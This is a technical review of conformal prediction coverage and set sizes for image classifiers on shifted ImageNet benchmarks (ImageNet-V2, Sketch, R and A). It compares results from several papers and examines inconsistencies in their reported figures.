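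Suppose a Flickr candidate and an original image both have a measured selection frequency of 0.75. The Flickr image is more likely to be a mediocre one that its ten workers happened to rate too highly, because the Flickr pool contains many poor candidates. The original image had already passed a quality filter when ImageNet was built, so it is more likely to be a good one that scored low by chance. Matching the two therefore tends to put a harder image in the new set.

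Engstrom and colleagues analyze a simple model in which the matched set is a mixture. A share n/(n + c) of its images follows the original distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest follows that of the unfiltered Flickr pool, where n is the number of workers per image and c depends on the shape of the pool's distribution. Their illustration uses c = 4. With ten workers per image, 29 percent of the new set would then follow the unfiltered pool's distribution. Forty workers would reduce this share to 9 percent, but no finite number would eliminate it.

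The second study measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image and both sets mixed in the same grids. The original images averaged 85.2 percent and the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7 percent. In the first study, the ImageNet-V2 images had averaged slightly higher, at 73 percent against 71. Both averages probably rose because the second study screened its workers, but screening can't easily explain the reversed order, since the workers didn't know which set an image came from.

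The last step was to estimate how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers still contain some noise, and two ways of correcting for it reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The main estimate of the drop that selection frequency doesn't explain is 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

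I find the mechanism convincing, partly because it also shows up in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected under this mechanism. The exact size of the correction is less certain, because it depends on a fitted model of selection frequencies that nobody can observe directly. It also leaves out differences between workers, which Engstrom and colleagues think might explain more of the drop.

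### Replies and other explanations

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes the discrepancy as explained by statistical bias, but by the estimate above, about 30 percent of the drop is not explained by that bias.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared the accuracy of people and classifiers on the original test set and ImageNet-V2. Five members of the research team, which overlaps with the one that built ImageNet-V2, trained themselves on the 1,000 classes. They then labelled 1,000 images from each set, which were shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image. Each person's accuracy differed by less than one point between the two sets, while the classifiers in the study lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNet-V2.

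The human results don't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, because an image can be hard for a hurried crowd worker and a neural network but easy for someone who has spent weeks learning the classes. The results do rule out the possibility that ImageNet-V2 is full of images that nobody could label correctly.

A third explanation is that classifiers more often lose credit on ImageNet-V2 for naming something that is in the picture. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug, but have only one official label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that such images are more common in ImageNet-V2. They evaluated 315 models by taking as many top predictions as an image has valid labels, and found a much smaller gap between the two sets. This probably doesn't explain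 the whole gap, because the losses of 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues measured already allow for multiple labels.

The label problem also affects coverage. A prediction set that contains "laptop" but not the official label "desk" counts as a miss, so some of the lost coverage may come from sets that contain a correct label other than the official one.

Threshold sets lose nine points of coverage on ImageNet-V2 because a cutoff from the original images is too strict for the new ones. That loss is real, but the selection bias makes it a poor estimate of how much coverage would be lost on fresh images from the same source. If the coverage gap shrank in the same proportion as the accuracy drop, the loss on a properly matched replication would be about three points. This is a rough guess, since coverage need not follow accuracy.

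### Six classifiers with the original cutoff

Kasa and Taylor tested two ResNets and four vision transformers on ImageNet-V2. The two ViT models were first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, while the two DeiT models were trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. On the original images, coverage was between 0.898 and 0.900 in every case.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, V2 | Threshold coverage, V2 | APS coverage, V2 | RAPS coverage, V2 |
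|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.2% | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.766 (doubtful) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 67.0% | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.782 (doubtful) |
| DeiT-S | 81.3% | 70.7% | 0.811 | 0.901 | 0.840 |
| DeiT-B | 83.8% | 73.3% | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.838 |
| ViT-S | 81.3% | 70.3% | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.831 |
| ViT-B | 84.6% | 74.0% | 0.805 | 0.877 | 0.843 |

The average set sizes, on the original images and then on ImageNet-V2, were:

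| Classifier | Threshold | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.05 → 2.46 | 9.06 → 15.80 | 3.78 → 2.25 (doubtful) |
| ResNet-152 | 1.79 → 2.08 | 6.37 → 11.60 | 2.98 → 2.01 (doubtful) |
| DeiT-S | 1.42 → 1.61 | 90.53 → 133.04 | 2.09 → 2.64 |
| DeiT-B | 1.24 → 1.34 | 11.59 → 18.15 | 1.59 → 1.89 |
| ViT-S | 1.37 → 1.48 | 4.53 → 8.17 | 1.72 → 2.09 |
| ViT-B | 1.19 → 1.22 | 4.64 → 9.10 | 1.54 → 1.89 |

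Threshold coverage hardly depends on the classifier. Across the six classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 ranges from 63 to 74 percent, but threshold coverage ranges only from 0.805 to 0.815, a spread not much larger than sampling noise. ViT-B has the highest accuracy and the lowest threshold coverage. Kasa and Taylor observe that coverage generally rises with accuracy, but threshold coverage on this test set does not. Calibration gives every classifier the same 0.90 coverage on the original images, so a more accurate classifier starts with smaller sets but no extra coverage.

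The loss of coverage is hard to detect from set size. ViT-B's threshold sets grew only from 1.19 labels to 1.22, while the share of images whose true label they missed almost doubled, from 10 percent to 19.5 percent.

APS recovers a good part of the lost coverage with larger sets, which grew by 47 to 96 percent. Its coverage is still 2 to 4 points below the target for five of the six classifiers, although with ResNet-50 it reaches the target on brightened images that lower accuracy nearly as much as ImageNet-V2 does. With DeiT-S it reaches 0.901, but only with 133 labels per image, which is too many to be useful. With the four transformers, RAPS covers about three points more than the threshold score and adds 0.7 labels per image. That seems a reasonable trade, though coverage remains about six points below the target.

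### Why the RAPS figures for ResNets are doubtful

The average size of ResNet-50's RAPS sets fell by 40 percent on ImageNet-V2, and it also fell on brightened images. ResNet-152's RAPS sets shrank on ImageNet-V2 too, but the threshold and APS sets of both networks grew, as did the RAPS sets of all four transformers. A drop of 40 percent is hard to believe, although average set sizes can in principle move in opposite directions.

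Kasa and Taylor's results for Gaussian noise, one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, contain an inconsistency. One table gives coverage at each of the five severity levels, and another gives the average over the levels. For ResNet-50 with RAPS, the five values average 0.640, but the reported average is 0.487. For ResNet-152, the two figures are 0.706 and 0.576. The threshold results show that both tables describe the same experiment, although the first labels the corruption "Gaussian blur", since ResNet-50's five values average 0.484 and the reported average is 0.485. The RAPS figures for the transformers also agree to within 0.01.

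Coverage also falls on mildly brightened images. At the lowest severity, ResNet-50's threshold coverage is 0.871, a loss of about three points, and its RAPS coverage is 0.832, a loss of almost seven. The transformers' RAPS coverage is between 0.886 and 0.894.

A heavier rank penalty on the shifted images than during calibration would explain all of this, because it would shrink the sets and make them miss more labels, even on images almost identical to the originals. The five separate Gaussian noise values would then come from a run with consistent settings, where RAPS covers more than the threshold score at every severity, as it does for the transformers. This explanation is a guess based on the pattern of the numbers. Until someone reruns the experiment, the ResNet figures can't support the conclusion that RAPS does worse than the threshold score on ImageNet-V2.

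### Training a classifier to give small sets

*Conformal training* builds the calibration step into the classifier's training, whereas the methods so far leave the classifier unchanged. It splits each batch of training images in two, computes a cutoff from one half, forms prediction sets on the other, and penalises the network for large sets. Gradient-based training can't use the normal all-or-nothing steps of sorting scores and including labels in a set, so the method replaces them with smooth approximations. Because of these approximations, the trained network still needs ordinary calibration.

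Kasa and Taylor replaced the final layer of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They trained one version with the usual loss and another with conformal training, using the threshold score and a target coverage of 0.99.

| | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, conformal | Coverage, usual | Coverage, conformal | Set size, usual | Set size, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 76.9% | 72.4% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
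| ImageNet-V2 | 64.7% | 60.5% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 50.8 | 47.0 |

Conformal training made the sets about 7 percent smaller and lowered accuracy by more than four points, but it made no visible difference to coverage on ImageNet-V2. There was no strong reason to expect a difference, because the method favors small sets on images like those in the training data and does not adjust the cutoff for harder ones. Coverage is reported to only two decimals, so a difference of up to about a point could be hidden.

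The coverage gap is smaller at a target of 0.99 than at 0.90 (two points rather than nine), but the relative increase in misses is larger. At 0.99, the sets miss about three labels in a hundred instead of the intended one, while at 0.90 the misses roughly double.

### Zero-shot models in 2026

The six classifiers above all learned from ImageNet labels. Sharma and Dutta (2026) instead tested zero-shot vision-language models and found APS coverage on ImageNet-V2 of 0.888 for CLIP, 0.871 for OpenCLIP and 0.877 for SigLIP with softmax values. These numbers are fairly comparable with Kasa and Taylor's because both papers use nearly the same procedure on this test set.

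The three gaps, of 1.2, 2.9 and 2.3 points, are close to those of the older classifiers. Even CLIP's gap is more than three times the standard deviation expected from chance. CLIP never trained on ImageNet labels, so its gap fits the view that coverage drops because the new images are harder, not because models overfit to the old test set.

### Calibrating on ImageNet-V2 itself

Other papers report coverage of almost exactly 0.90 on ImageNet-V2 because they took their cutoffs from ImageNet-V2 images. Angelopoulos and colleagues, as described earlier, used 5,000 of these images, so the guarantee applied in full. Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), who introduced a score function called SAPS in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, also calibrated on ImageNet-V2, and coverage again returned to the target. These results don't show how well coverage holds when the cutoff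 comes from a different set of images.

Recalibration seems a practical remedy for anyone who can label some of the new images, and it takes fewer than 5,000 of them. With 100 labelled images, expected coverage returns to 0.90 or slightly above. Coverage from any one calibration would typically be off by about three points, which is still much better than the nine-point shortfall without recalibration.

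## How much is lost on sketches and artistic renditions?

Coverage loss depends heavily on the classifier. On ImageNet-Sketch, APS sets contain the true label for 64 percent of images with a conventional ImageNet classifier and about 86 percent with zero-shot vision-language models. Zero-shot models also do better on ImageNet-R, but some of that lead may come from how the papers handle the labels.

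### Where the images came from

Haohan Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch in 2019 by searching the web for images using "sketch of" followed by each class name. They kept only black-and-white results and deleted the wrong ones by hand. Where too few were left, they added flipped and rotated copies. The dataset has about 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-R in 2021. The R stands for renditions, which include paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, toys and sculptures. Most of the images come from Flickr, and crowd workers and then graduate students checked the labels. The collection covers only 200 classes, partly because some objects are drawn far more often than others. It has about 150 images per class on average.

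Annotators for the original ImageNet were instructed to select photographs and exclude drawings and paintings. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet therefore learn from few renditions of any kind.

### Two very different results on ImageNet-Sketch

The lower figure comes from Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*. They set the cutoff on ordinary ImageNet validation images for a target of 0.90 and applied it to the sketches. Coverage was 0.64 with APS and 0.38 with either the threshold score or RAPS. They used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 in their ImageNet experiments, but they don't name the network in the passage with these figures. Both are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, so the comparison with zero-shot models is much the same for either one.

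Sharma and Dutta found far smaller losses in 2026 with CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP:

| | Conventional network (2022) | Zero-shot models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
| Training data | Labelled ImageNet photographs | Images and text from the web |
| Threshold coverage | 0.38 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| APS coverage | 0.64 | 0.860 to 0.864 |
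| RAPS coverage | 0.38 | 0.813 to 0.851 |

APS keeps the most coverage in both studies. Yilmaz and Heckel note that methods with smaller sets tend to have larger coverage gaps under the same shift, and the 2026 results fit this pattern. But the size of the gap differs widely between the studies. The APS sets omit 36 percent of the true labels with the conventional network and about 14 percent with the zero-shot models.

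The conventional network also loses much more coverage on sketches than on new photographs. ResNet-50's APS coverage on ImageNet-V2 was 0.863, a gap of about four points, compared with 26 points for the conventional network on sketches. The zero-shot models' gap grows only slightly, from 1.2–2.9 points on ImageNet-V2 to about four on sketches.

A change in the subtypes within each class can reduce coverage as much as a change of drawing style. Yilmaz and Heckel also trained a ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on a task with 17 broad animal classes. For the class "domestic cat", for example, the calibration images showed tiger cats and Egyptian cats, while the shifted images showed Persian and Siamese cats. APS coverage fell from the target of 0.90 to 0.68, although all the images were ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

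### Does accuracy explain the disagreement?

The conventional network is probably much less accurate on sketches than the zero-shot models. In all of Kasa and Taylor's tests of ResNet-50 on shifted images, threshold coverage was at least as high as accuracy, apart from rounding. If that holds here, the conventional network's accuracy is at most 38 percent, since its threshold coverage is 0.38. The zero-shot models classify 48 to 66 percent of the sketches correctly.

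Among the zero-shot models, however, higher accuracy does not bring higher APS coverage:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Sketch | APS coverage, Sketch | APS set size, original → Sketch | RAPS coverage, Sketch | RAPS set size, Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.5% | 48.3% | 0.861 | 11.5 → 26.7 | 0.813 | 8.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.5% | 56.1% | 0.860 | 5.5 → 14.1 | 0.830 | 5.1 |
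| SigLIP | 75.4% | 66.3% | 0.864 | 5.0 → 9.3 | 0.851 | 4.0 |

SigLIP's accuracy on the sketches is 18 percentage points higher than CLIP's, but their APS coverage is almost equal. With larger versions of the three models, accuracy rises to as much as 73 percent, while APS coverage stays between 0.85 and 0.87.

To see why, split coverage into two parts:

coverage = accuracy × (coverage when the top label is right) + (1 − accuracy) × (coverage when the top label is wrong).

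Sharma and Dutta report that APS sets contained the true label for 97 to 99 percent of the sketches a model classified correctly and 65 to 75 percent of those it misclassified. Putting each model's accuracy into the formula gives a coverage of roughly 0.75 on CLIP's errors and 0.65 on SigLIP's. CLIP spreads its probability over more labels, so its sets are almost three times as large as SigLIP's and contain the true label more often when it misclassifies a sketch, which makes up for its lower accuracy. RAPS penalises large sets, so set size offsets less of CLIP's lower accuracy, and RAPS coverage does rise with accuracy.

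The formula also shows that accuracy alone cannot explain the 2022 result. Suppose a zero-shot model got every sketch wrong but its sets still contained the true label 65 to 75 percent of the time. Its coverage would still be higher than the conventional network's 0.64. The conventional network's sets must therefore also miss the true label more often when the network is wrong, when it is right, or both. The most likely cause is confident errors, where the network puts nearly all its probability on a few wrong labels and the sum reaches the cutoff before the true label is added.

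This calculation is weakened by the fact that the two coverage rates would probably change if accuracy fell. A model that got every sketch wrong would presumably also rank the true label lower. But the calculation still shows that comparing accuracy is not enough to predict coverage.

### Other differences between the studies

Training data is the most obvious remaining explanation. Web collections probably contain many drawings, so sketches may be less of a shift for the zero-shot models. The models also differ in architecture, and the zero-shot ones use text descriptions in place of fixed outputs. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributes.

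The two studies' conformal procedures seem too similar for the differences to matter much. Both calibrate on original validation images and test over all 1,000 labels. Yilmaz and Heckel randomize APS and Sharma and Dutta do not, but randomization has little effect on the APS sets and is not used in the threshold score. RAPS is harder to compare because its coverage depends on the penalty.

The wording of the text descriptions has little effect on coverage either. CLIP and OpenCLIP normally average 80 phrasings of each class name. When Sharma and Dutta gave all three models the single phrase "a photo of a", followed by the class name, APS coverage on the sketches stayed between 0.858 and 0.865. CLIP's accuracy fell by about two points and its sets grew by about two labels.

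The 2022 and 2026 figures describe different kinds of classifier, so both can be right, but neither is a general value for coverage on sketches. The 2022 figure is the better guide for a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, although it comes from one network on one test set, which is weak evidence for a whole class of models.

### How far is the cutoff from the right one?

One can also express the loss as the target that would have been needed on the original images to get the desired coverage on the shifted ones. Yilmaz and Heckel write this higher target as 1 − β, where β is the error rate to allow during calibration.

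CLIP's results at several targets give a rough value of β for APS on the sketches:

| Target on original images | Coverage on Sketch | Set size on Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.862 | 26.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.928 | 49.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.984 | 139.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 453.4 |

Based on interpolation between the first two rows, a target of about 0.93 (β of about 0.07 instead of 0.10) would give 0.90 coverage on the sketches, with a little under 40 labels per set. This small correction would make the sets about 50% larger. Finding β normally requires labelled sketches, although some methods estimate the correction from unlabelled images.

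Calibrating on labelled images from a milder shift also recovers some of the coverage lost on sketches. Sharma and Dutta took the APS cutoff from ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are only slightly harder than the originals, instead of from the original validation set. Coverage on the sketches rose from 0.859 to 0.878 for CLIP, from 0.858 to 0.892 for OpenCLIP and from 0.862 to 0.886 for SigLIP, which is between about half and four fifths of the loss. A cutoff taken from the sketches gives higher coverage than intended on the original photographs, about 0.93.

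Even when average coverage looks acceptable, some classes of sketches are almost never covered.

### Conventional classifiers on ImageNet-R

Kasa and Taylor did not test ImageNet-Sketch, but they ran their six classifiers on ImageNet-R with the cutoff from the original validation images:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Threshold coverage | APS coverage | RAPS coverage | Threshold set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
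|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 0.504 | 0.710 | 0.489 (doubtful) | 3.37 | 26.55 | 3.49 (doubtful) |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3% | 0.534 | 0.723 | 0.528 (doubtful) | 2.74 | 22.72 | 3.14 (doubtful) |
| DeiT-S | 46.0% | 0.508 | 0.851 | 0.588 | 1.39 | 73.53 | 5.25 |
| DeiT-B | 53.4% | 0.554 | 0.809 | 0.626 | 1.01 | 43.12 | 3.66 |
| ViT-S | 46.1% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.592 | 1.32 | 26.30 | 3.59 |
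| ViT-B | 56.8% | 0.581 | 0.836 | 0.679 | 0.95 | 27.47 | 3.20 |

Threshold-score sets meant to have 90 percent coverage miss the true label for 42 to 50 percent of sketches and artistic renditions, compared with about 19 percent of ImageNet-V2 images. With ViT-B, the sets contain the true label only 1.3 percentage points more often than the model's top prediction is correct.

APS coverage is 19 to 34 points higher than the threshold score's, but APS returns 23 to 74 labels per image. DeiT-S has the highest APS coverage and by far the largest sets. With the four transformers, RAPS adds 7 to 10 points over the threshold score and returns three to five labels. The RAPS figures for the ResNets are doubtful for the same reason as on ImageNet-V2.

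*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports matching values of 50 percent coverage and 3.4 labels per set for ResNet-50 with the threshold score. It also tests an uncalibrated method that adds labels until their softmax values sum to at least 0.90. This method covered 69 percent of the ImageNet-R images with 20.9 labels per set, close to the 71 percent and 26.6 labels of calibrated APS. Most of APS's coverage advantage over the threshold score here therefore comes from adding up probabilities rather than from calibration on photographs.

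### Two hundred labels or a thousand?

On ImageNet-R, researchers can let the classifier choose among all 1,000 labels, or remove the 800 that never occur and recompute the softmax over the rest. The choice affects accuracy, coverage and set size.

Take a classifier with five labels and a test set that contains only B, D and E. The true label of one painting is B. Removing A and C leaves a total probability of 0.40, so the softmax divides each remaining probability by 0.40:

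| Label | In the test set | Probability, five labels | APS score, five labels | Probability, three labels | APS score, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | – |
| B (true) | yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | no | 0.20 | 0.90 | – | – |
| D | yes | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| E | yes | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With all five labels, the classifier's best guess is A, but the true label is B. A threshold set with a probability cutoff of 0.35 is {A}, which misses the true label. An APS set with a score cutoff of 0.92 is {A, B, C}. With three labels, the best guess becomes B. If the cutoffs stay the same, the threshold set becomes {B} and the APS set shrinks to {B, D}.

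The cutoffs should be recalibrated for three labels, though, because removing labels makes the calibration photographs easier too, which would make the cutoff stricter. If the probability cutoff rose from 0.35 to 0.80, the threshold set for the painting would be empty and miss B again. The apparent gain in coverage came from applying a cutoff calibrated over five labels to a test over three.

Removing wrong labels cannot lower a classifier's accuracy. With the cutoff held fixed, it cannot lower threshold coverage either, but APS coverage can rise or fall. If only A and B were in the test set, A would still rank above B but the labels below B would be gone, so B's APS score would rise from 0.70 to 1.00 and the APS set would miss B.

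Sharma and Dutta's test with added labels, described earlier, had the opposite mismatch, because its cutoff was set over fewer labels than the 1,000 used in testing. Threshold coverage fell by less than two points when 250 labels were missing at calibration, by four to five when 500 were, and by 11 to 12 when 750 were. The loss grows quickly when most labels are missing at calibration, as they would be with a cutoff set over 200 labels.

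### Which study used which labels?

Sharma and Dutta calibrate and test over the same 200 labels on ImageNet-R, which isolates the change in style. Yilmaz and Heckel keep all 1,000 labels, so the class frequencies change too, and 800 classes have no test images. They describe this setting as deliberately adverse, because in practice the new images may not include every class.

Kasa and Taylor do not state how many labels they used in their ImageNet-R tests, but their set sizes suggest that they removed the 800 absent labels. They used one cutoff for all test sets. DeiT-S's APS sets average 90.5 labels on the original images and between 132 and 253 on ImageNet-V2 and the four corruptions, but only 73.5 on ImageNet-R and 69.4 on ImageNet-A, which also has 200 classes. ResNet-50 has the same accuracy, 36.2 percent, on motion-blurred images and ImageNet-R, but its APS sets average 118 labels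 on the blurred images and 27 on ImageNet-R.

The set sizes are not proof, because paintings and cartoons may produce sharper outputs than blurred photographs. But if the inference is right, Kasa and Taylor used a cutoff for 1,000 labels in a test over 200, and their threshold coverage of 0.50 to 0.58 is higher than it would be with calibration matched to the 200 labels. Only the experiment's code or a rerun could show whether they did this.

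### Zero-shot models on ImageNet-R

When calibration and testing both use 200 labels, APS coverage on ImageNet-R is 0.901 for CLIP, 0.875 for OpenCLIP and 0.905 for SigLIP. The average set sizes are 5.9, 2.7 and 2.7 labels. Coverage on a single split with about 5,000 calibration images would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so CLIP and SigLIP are on target but OpenCLIP is below it. Sharma and Dutta describe OpenCLIP as the most robust of the three on renditions, which contradicts their own figures.

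Although the pictures look very different from photographs, coverage holds because the true-label scores change little. Sharma and Dutta found that the median APS score of the true label was nearly the same on ImageNet-R as on the original images.

The zero-shot models' coverage is 16 to 20 points above ResNet-50's 0.710. A mismatch in labels is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since APS lost at most 3.7 points in the test on ordinary photographs. But OpenCLIP leads ViT-B by only four points, and the different handling of labels could account for most of that. According to Sharma and Dutta, Kasa and Taylor found that marginal coverage holds on shifted versions of ImageNet while coverage of individual classes fails. The ImageNet-R results do not support the claim about marginal coverage, since all six classifiers fall short of the target by at least 4.9 points with every score function.

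In the zero-shot results, APS coverage is higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch for all three models. This does not show that coloured renditions are easier than sketches, because the ImageNet-Sketch tests use all 1,000 classes and the ImageNet-R tests use only 200. Testing the sketches on the same 200 classes would separate the effect of image style from that of the set of classes.

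## What happens on images selected because a classifier got them wrong?

For most classifiers, coverage is lower on ImageNet-A than on the other natural shifts. With a ResNet-50, APS sets contain the true label for 20 percent of the images and threshold sets for 3 percent. Coverage is this low largely because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that ResNet-50s misclassified. Across 17 other classifiers, APS coverage ranges from 40 to 88 percent, still below the 90 percent target.

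### How the images were chosen

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted unaltered photographs that people recognise and classifiers do not. They picked 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that any confusion between two of them would be a serious mistake. Taking a Persian cat for a candle is one, while mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers is not. They downloaded candidates from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where users label photographs of animals, and then narrowed them down in four steps:

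1. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each image. If any crop came out right, the image was dropped.
2. An image also went if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15 percent.
3. No single confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear more than 15 times.
4. Graduate students chose clear images that showed only one of the classes.

Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 remained after the third step, and the students chose 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in total, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90 percent of them correctly. Because the students chose the final images, few misses on ImageNet-A should come from a second valid object in the picture. Such misses are a concern on ImageNet-V2.

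### Six classifiers with the original cutoff

Kasa and Taylor applied their usual cutoffs:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Threshold coverage | Threshold set size | APS coverage | APS set size | RAPS coverage | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.03% | 0.029 | 3.08 | 0.203 | 16.13 | 0.020 (doubtful) | 3.08 (doubtful) |
| ResNet-152 | 5.95% | 0.176 | 3.08 | 0.402 | 15.86 | 0.165 (doubtful) | 3.05 (doubtful) |
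| DeiT-S | 25.95% | 0.396 | 2.25 | 0.828 | 69.38 | 0.519 | 5.19 |
| DeiT-B | 38.80% | 0.469 | 1.41 | 0.745 | 30.66 | 0.591 | 3.27 |
| ViT-S | 26.75% | 0.375 | 1.75 | 0.673 | 13.95 | 0.478 | 3.29 |
| ViT-B | 43.05% | 0.486 | 1.20 | 0.803 | 16.39 | 0.636 | 3.13 |

An accuracy of 0.03 percent means about two of the 7,500 images were classified correctly, fewer than with random guessing. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17 percent. Kasa and Taylor therefore probably tested one of the networks used to select the images, or a close copy.

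For that network, the filter almost determines the coverage of threshold sets. It caps the true label's probability at 0.15, so a threshold set with a probability cutoff above 0.15 would miss the true label on every image. The measured coverage of 0.029 suggests that the cutoff was somewhat below 0.15, or that a few images exceeded the cap because of differences in cropping.

APS depends less on the filter because its score also depends on the wrong labels' probabilities. Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.10 on two images and the score cutoff is 0.92. On the first image, the wrong labels ranked above it have a combined probability of 0.40, so the score is 0.50 and the set includes the true label. On the second, one wrong label has a probability of 0.88, so the score is 0.98 and the set misses the true label. The ResNet-50's APS coverage is 0.203, so its sets miss the true label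 on about four images in five, as in the second example.

The RAPS value of 0.020 is in doubt for the reason given about the ResNet rows in the discussion of ImageNet-V2. RAPS covers 10 to 15 percentage points more than the threshold score with the four transformers, but about a point less with both ResNets. A rerun with consistent settings would probably put ResNet-50's coverage between 0.029 and 0.203.

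With the threshold method, set size again barely reflects the loss of coverage. ViT-B's sets averaged 1.19 labels on the original images and 1.20 on these, but the share of sets that missed the true label rose from 10 percent to 51 percent.

### How much coverage does set size buy?

DeiT-S is less accurate than DeiT-B (26 percent versus 39 percent), but its APS coverage is eight points higher. Its sets are also more than twice as large, with 69 labels versus 31.

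Random sets give a baseline for judging this. A set of k labels drawn at random from K possible ones contains the true label with probability k/K, so the expected coverage of random sets is their average size divided by K. The answer depends on the label space, which Kasa and Taylor don't state. Besides the set sizes discussed for ImageNet-R, their accuracy for ResNet-152 points to 200 labels, since it is close to the 6.1 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, apparently over 200 labels. The table gives both versions:

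| Classifier | APS set size | APS coverage | Random sets, 200 labels | Random sets, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1 | 0.203 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-152 | 15.9 | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| DeiT-S | 69.4 | 0.828 | 0.347 | 0.069 |
| DeiT-B | 30.7 | 0.745 | 0.153 | 0.031 |
| ViT-S | 14.0 | 0.673 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| ViT-B | 16.4 | 0.803 | 0.082 | 0.016 |

If there were 200 labels, random sets as large as those of DeiT-S would cover 35 percent of the images. DeiT-S would beat its random baseline by 48 points, and DeiT-B, the more accurate network, would beat its own by 59. With 1,000 labels, the margins would be 76 points for DeiT-S and 71 for DeiT-B, so DeiT-S would keep its lead.

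Adding 39 random labels to each DeiT-B set would match the set size of DeiT-S and raise DeiT-B's coverage from 0.745 to about 0.80, assuming 200 labels and sets of equal size. This would close about 70 percent of the coverage gap without using the classifier to choose the extra labels. Adding the next labels in DeiT-B's own ranking should do better, so its coverage would probably match or exceed that of DeiT-S.

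Large sets don't help much when the classifier ranks labels poorly, though. With APS, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and ViT-B all return about 16 labels per image, but their coverage is 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80. Yilmaz and Heckel's rule that smaller sets tend to lose more coverage is for comparing conformal methods under the same shift. It holds for each of the four transformers in the table above, but it can't be used to compare classifiers.

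ViT-B looks like the best of the six for practical use. Its coverage is 2.5 points lower than DeiT-S's, but its prediction sets contain 53 fewer labels per image.

### Zero-shot models in 2026

Sharma and Dutta calibrated and tested over the same 200 labels and found APS coverage of 0.817 for CLIP, 0.649 for OpenCLIP and 0.739 for SigLIP. Their averages over the four natural shifts imply about 7.7 labels per APS set on ImageNet-A. Random sets of that size would cover 4 percent of the images, so set size alone explains little of the coverage.

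Only CLIP and SigLIP change places from the order on ImageNet-R, where they were almost level. The more informative change is in the spread across the three models, which grew from at most 3 points on ImageNet-R to 17 on ImageNet-A.

Larger versions of all three models recover some of the coverage. The score rise in the table is the increase in the true label's median APS score from the validation images to ImageNet-A.

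| Model, smallest → middle → largest | Accuracy | APS coverage | Score rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% → 71% → 77% | 0.82 → 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.087 → 0.044 → 0.020 |
| OpenCLIP | 38% → 54% → 59% | 0.65 → 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.272 → 0.178 → 0.160 |
| SigLIP | 44% → 61% → 80% | 0.74 → 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.172 → 0.087 → 0.014 |

On ImageNet-Sketch, by contrast, larger models gained accuracy but no coverage. Sharma and Dutta relate the coverage gain on ImageNet-A to the shrinking rise in scores. Across all nine models, the smaller the rise, the higher the coverage. This is a weak explanation, because coverage is the share of true-label scores below the cutoff, so the two would be expected to move together.

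Accuracy again predicts coverage poorly across models. The smallest CLIP model is 50 percent accurate and the largest OpenCLIP model 59 percent, but the CLIP model's coverage is eight points higher. Sharma and Dutta also tested three models of the smallest size trained on other web collections. MetaCLIP is 50 percent accurate with APS coverage of 0.828, DataComp is 48 percent accurate with coverage of 0.751, and DFN is 47 percent accurate with coverage of 0.696. On ImageNet-Sketch, DFN also returned the smallest sets of the three and MetaCLIP the largest, so sharper probabilities probably explain much of the difference in coverage.

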